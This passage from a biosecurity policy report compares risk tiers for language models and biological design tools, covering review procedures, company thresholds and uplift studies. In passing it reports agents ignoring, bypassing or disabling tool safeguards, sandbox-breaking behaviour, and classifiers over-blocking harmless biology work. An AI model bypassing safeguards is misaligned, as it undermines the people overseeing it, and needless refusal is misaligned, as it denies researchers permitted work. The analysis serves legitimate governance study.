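If the calculator works, it could serve as the short screen for a default tier, provided that someone checks the answers. RAND calls its estimate "calibrated", which would ideally mean that about 10% of the models given a 10% chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous, but there are too few known cases to check this. RAND could more realistically compare the calculator's scores with expert ratings, starting with the 57 tools in the index. Because the calculator counts release plans, a developer could get a better score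 by promising API-only access and then publish the weights anyway. A scheme that used the score would therefore need a separate result for the model alone.

The observatory may find new tools faster than altered versions of old ones, because automated searches depend on technical descriptions and someone who posts a fine-tuned model may write only a line or two about it. Hosting sites could help by asking people who upload a model to name the one it is based on.

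### Who can ask for a review

The Biosecurity Data Levels have the most complete procedure, with deadlines and independent appeals, although they grade data rather than models. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the US health department and the Environmental Protection Agency already let people appeal to independent tribunals. None of the eight schemes appears to have a comparable procedure for changing a model's tier.

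| Question | Closest existing answer | What no scheme appears to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review? | The developer sets the level (NTI framework), or the lead scientist classifies the data (Biosecurity Data Levels) | Whether a host, funder or outside researcher can request one for someone else's model |
| How often? | "Periodic" assessment (Zakaria), or regular revision of the data rules | A fixed interval for reviewing a model |
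| How quickly? | A guaranteed timeline for data decisions | How many days a model review may take |
| Can the developer appeal? | Yes, to an independent body, for data | An appeal against a model's tier, and which tier applies in the meantime |

In their recommendations, Carter and Butchello set no date for revisiting their levels and name nobody to settle disputes. That is understandable in a voluntary framework, where a developer who disagrees can choose another level. But once a tier carries legal duties, developers need a way to contest it.

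A workable arrangement would let developers, hosts, funders and government agencies request a review at any time. Outside researchers could also request one if they submitted specific evidence, such as a test result or a fine-tuned version with new abilities. Requiring evidence would discourage competitors from filing complaints just to delay a rival's release. The evidence should go to the reviewer confidentially because it may describe a dangerous ability.

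Scheduled reviews could be limited to models in the upper tiers. The select agent list is reviewed every two years, which is probably too slow for these models. Reviewing them once a year, and the rest only when someone reports an event that warrants review, would keep the number of reviews manageable. A sudden advance in AI agents or laboratory automation might justify reviewing a whole category early.

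A developer who appeals should see the reasons for the decision and the test results for their own model, and people who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. If the weights are still private, the higher tier should apply until the appeal is decided, since publishing them during the appeal would make the outcome irrelevant. A slow review would then keep the restrictions in place, so the appeal needs a short deadline, perhaps 60 days. If the weights are already public, removing them during the appeal protects much less, and the regulator could reasonably let hosts keep the files available until the decision unless the evidence of danger is strong.

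## One scheme or two for language models and biological design tools

Language model developers also grade their models by how much the models could help someone cause biological harm, but these tiers have little connection with the schemes for biological AI models. The separation made sense while chatbots could only discuss biology and design tools were useful only to people who knew how to run them. AI agents can now operate some design tools, so regulators have to decide whether to keep two schemes, merge them or link them.

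### More people or worse harm

The case for two schemes starts from a distinction in Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) between how many people can cause harm and how bad the harm can be. Language models mainly let more people do what experts already could. They explain unfamiliar subjects, help people work out why an experiment failed, and may eventually direct laboratory robots. Biological design tools mainly increase the worst harm that skilled people could cause. A future tool might, for instance, help an expert give a pathogen several dangerous traits at once.

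Sandbrink uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to make biological weapons but failed, even though its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks the researcher probably lacked practical laboratory skills. An AI laboratory assistant might have helped him, but a design tool would probably have been little use to a group that struggled with known agents. Sandbrink adds that language models could encourage more attempts just by making the work look easy.

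The two kinds of model also need different safeguards. Checks on users suit language models, because people with few skills are unlikely to bypass them and only a few companies can afford to train the leading models. But a skilled team may already have legitimate access to a design tool, or know another way to get it. To stop such teams, Sandbrink would rely more on DNA screening, intelligence work and international norms, though he would also explore restricting access to some design tools.

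Language models and design tools also need different tests. Researchers can test a language model by comparing what people achieve with and without it. For a design tool, they need to know whether its designs are better than those an expert could produce by other means. A language model could be poor at design and still help a beginner a good deal.

The distinction between language models and biological design tools is less clear than it was in 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Skilled people therefore use language models too. Claude has also designed new proteins autonomously, and Chan and colleagues report that laboratory experiments validated them.

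### Anthropic's safety levels and CB thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. The levels require stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-2 was the standard for models of the time. ASL-3 was for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping people develop biological weapons, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents.

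The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate, or if Anthropic had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stricter.

Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, describes four layers of protection planned for ASL-3:

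- vetting of partners who need the usual safeguards adjusted
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring that examines suspicious exchanges more closely
- a rapid response when someone finds a way round the safeguards

The plans also cover security for the weights, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access.

The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it.

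In May 2026, Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The old version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, makes this comparison in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification. In its own history of the policy, Anthropic says the update "revises" the threshold to fit the threat better. The new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists.

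### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is rated High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against what that person could do using the tools available in 2021.

A model can reach Critical in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. The second route grades the model together with its tools and equipment, which is unusual among the published tiers.

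At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model during development and have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The halt can be temporary. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, not biology. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

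### Where recent models stand

No company mentioned here has reported a model reaching its upper biological threshold, but several have applied stricter safeguards than their models' tiers required.

| Model | Biological placement | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Anthropic was unsure whether it had reached the threshold | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google DeepMind's critical level, but at its alert threshold | Precautionary measures |
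| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met | Protections for both thresholds |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) | High | Approved organisations only |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | CB-2 not met | Verified users for Mythos, stricter blocks for Fable |

The news site gentic.news describes the Opus 4 and Mythos 5 decisions. It argues that poor measurement biases companies towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution. Google DeepMind's alert threshold is one such level. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the Gemini placement and also confirms that OpenAI classed the earlier GPT-5.5 as High.

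*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes results from Anthropic's system card on expert teams that used Mythos 5.2 to work on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

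The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what result would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic used a threshold fixed in advance or decided after seeing the results.

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On one test of biological risk knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Since the weights are the same, the difference must come from how OpenAI set up the two versions. To avoid mistaking refusals for ignorance, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. Rosalind's was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. A biological design tool that never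 refuses would not need this correction.

Anthropic also offers one model in two versions. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, but organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for life scientists, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both companies' arrangements thus resemble NTI's, in which the model's grade stays the same and the duties depend on how people use it.

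Placing a model in a risk tier does not protect anyone if its safeguards are off. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Regulators would therefore need to check a company's safeguards as well as its test results.

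### What the uplift studies measured

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the other resources available to them. The most direct evidence of uplift in laboratory work comes from a randomized trial published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow, and only some of the novices had access to mid-2025 language models. Chan and colleagues report that those with access were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

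The trial's design was strong. Marshall and colleagues note that the researchers registered their plan in advance and that the investigators did not know who had which resources. However, so few people in either group finished the whole workflow that the trial could have missed a real effect. Suppose each group had 75 people and 5% finished unaided, which is about four. If the language model doubled that rate, about eight would finish, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

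Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In a 2026 study with eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The same ratio could describe a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%, and the second would be far more worrying.

ABC-Bench tested AI agents instead of people. Every agent beat the median expert on tasks that covered designing DNA fragments, evading checks on DNA orders and programming laboratory robots. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts from an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequences. In a test on practical problems in virology, the best language model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%.

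These studies suggest that language models help much more with computer work than with bench work, although the trial's models are now more than a year old. They also support the worry about combining language models with design tools, because running a design tool is computer work, where a language model is likely to help most.

How much a model helps probably also depends on the user. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They cite junior researchers who successfully edited genes with help from an AI agent. A trial that recruits only novices could therefore underestimate the benefit to people with a little training.

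### The case for separate schemes

The companies behind the leading language models can pay for trials and round-the-clock monitoring. OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. Few of the academic laboratories that build biological AI models could run a 153-person trial or staff a monitoring team. Zakaria argues that regulators can restrict the enormous computing resources behind a leading language model but have no such control over a tool that needs only modest resources to train.

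The safeguards don't transfer well either. Zakaria notes that existing frameworks for language models concentrate on content filters and refusals, which suit a system that answers questions in words. BioTIER, the work by Marshall and colleagues, shows how specialised such a scheme can become. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three tiers:

| Tier of information | Questions | Who should get an answer |
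|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The last group of questions checks for refusals that would hinder ordinary science. A model that accepts only protein sequences could not take any of these questions as input.

Companies can also correct mistakes in a hosted language model fairly quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks in Fable 5 by about 85% because the classifiers had stopped too many harmless requests, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic can tighten the classifiers again if they prove too loose,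 but a laboratory can't tighten safeguards on a design tool after publishing its weights, so its first decision has to be much closer to right.

These are good reasons for separate tests and duties but weaker reasons for separate definitions of harm, because the kind of model an attacker used makes no difference to the victim.

### The case for one scheme

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on agents and biological tools, drawing on experts from its member companies and elsewhere. It describes how an agent could choose a suitable design tool, prepare the input, interpret the output and pass the result to another tool. A person now needs training in both biology and computing to do this. An agent could make the tools easier for beginners to use, and could also extend what experts can achieve by coordinating several tools and searching many more designs. It would then combine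 the two effects that Sandbrink's distinction assigns to separate kinds of model. Sandbrink had already warned in 2023 that the two kinds together could make the worst harms both more severe and more widely accessible.

The brief also gives reasons to doubt that safeguards on only one of the two types of model would be enough. Experimental work suggests that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into individual tools. Agents might also become able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. Progress in language models would then weaken the restrictions on a design tool even if the tool itself had not changed, and an office that monitored only design tools might not notice.

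Monitoring is harder too, because signs of misuse may be scattered across tool requests, code and data access. The company that hosts the agent sees the plan but perhaps not the biological results, while the host of the design tool sees only a few sequences.

The Forum represents AI companies, and its brief mostly describes what could happen. The measurements are still early, since Lee and colleagues tested only the first steps of using a tool. The brief is persuasive on the need to test combinations, but it does not show that every design tool should fall under the rules for leading language models. A group with a harmless protein predictor would gain nothing from filing the same reports as OpenAI.

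### Shared tiers with separate tests

A compromise would use the same tiers of harm for language models and biological design tools but test each differently. The top tier would cover harm that spreads widely, and the tier just below would cover severe harm that doesn't spread. Systems that combine the two kinds of model would get a further assessment.

| | Language model | Design tool | Agent with design tools |
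|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | How much more people can do with it | How much better its designs are than other methods allow | How much more people can do with both than with either |
| Safe tests | Trials and question sets, with refusals removed or corrected for | Benchmarks and laboratory tests of harmless designs | Harmless projects from start to finish |
| Likely safeguards | Classifiers and verified access | Withheld weights and checks on users | Approval for risky steps, logs and human review |
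| Who is responsible | The company that develops it | The developer, with outside help | Whoever offers the combination |

The further assessment should isolate what the combination adds. Let *u* be the share of people who complete a harmless task unaided, *l* the share who complete it with a language model, *d* with a design tool, and *b* with both. The extra effect is

*b* − *l* − *d* + *u*.

Suppose 2% of novices succeed unaided, 10% with the language model, and 3% with the design tool, which most novices can't operate. The separate gains are 8 and 1 percentage points, so adding them to the unaided rate predicts that 11% would succeed with both. If 40% actually succeeded, the extra effect would be 29 points, and testing each tool separately would not have revealed it.

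Testing every combination would be impractical, because five language models and the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index would make 5,655 pairs. Assessors could more easily test the most capable available agent with the 28 tools the index rated red or amber. But an agent can use several tools in one project, and even 28 tools make 378 pairs. Assessors would therefore have to choose a sample of realistic projects and repeat the tests when a clearly better agent appeared.

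Responsibility is easy to assign when a company sells an agent with design tools attached, but harder when a tool's weights are public, because users can connect the tool to any agent without telling anyone. In that case, an assessor should grade the tool as if a capable agent were already operating it. This would not raise the tier of a simple binding predictor, since even an agent that runs it expertly gets only a prediction about binding. But it might well raise the tier of a general genome model that is currently too difficult for most people to use.

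The compromise would also split some existing tiers. A language model at CB-1 may help novices with a toxin or with a contagious disease, and the shared scheme would place these two harms in different tiers. Companies would therefore have to report which kind of harm their tests covered. They may be reluctant to publish this, but they could give it to the regulator in confidence.

### When two tiers are equivalent

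Two tiers are equivalent if the models in them would add about the same expected harm without safeguards, even if the harm arises in different ways. If *n* is the number of attempts each year, *a* is how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and *h* is the number of deaths from a successful attempt, the added expected harm is *n* × *a* × *h*. This table uses hypothetical numbers.

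| | Language model | Design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100, by novices | 2, by expert teams |
| Added chance of success | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Deaths from a success | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Added expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |

The language model reaches 10 through the number of people it helps, and the design tool through the severity of the harm it helps people cause. Nobody knows the real values, so assessors can't show by calculation alone that the two models are equally risky, but they can at least make the same assumptions for both.

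The two language-model companies' tiers do not match. A model that helped a novice create a known agent, but not use it, could be High for OpenAI and still fall short of CB-1. A model that enabled an expert to develop a dangerous new threat could be Critical for OpenAI and still fall short of CB-2, which now requires the ability to replace world-leading specialists. The baselines may also differ. OpenAI measures help against the tools of 2021, whereas the computer-based study compared its novices with people who had today's internet. A model could look more helpful against the 2021 baseline only because search engines and free software have improved since then.

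Tiers with similar duties can also differ in the access they allow. OpenAI requires organisations seeking access to GPT-Rosalind-6 to show a legitimate mission and a credible use, which resembles the checks at NTI's level 3 or 4. But an approved user at those NTI levels may receive the full model, while OpenAI does not give users Rosalind's weights.

A regulator could use a panel of experts to test whether a tier represents the same level of risk for language models and design tools. Each member would read anonymous descriptions of a language model and a design tool from the same tier, with the evidence for each, and choose which would be worse to release without safeguards. If the panel chose the design tool about half the time over many pairs, the tiers would be reasonably matched. If it chose the design tool nine times out of ten, the threshold for design tools at that tier would be too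 high, and the regulator should lower it and ask the panel again.
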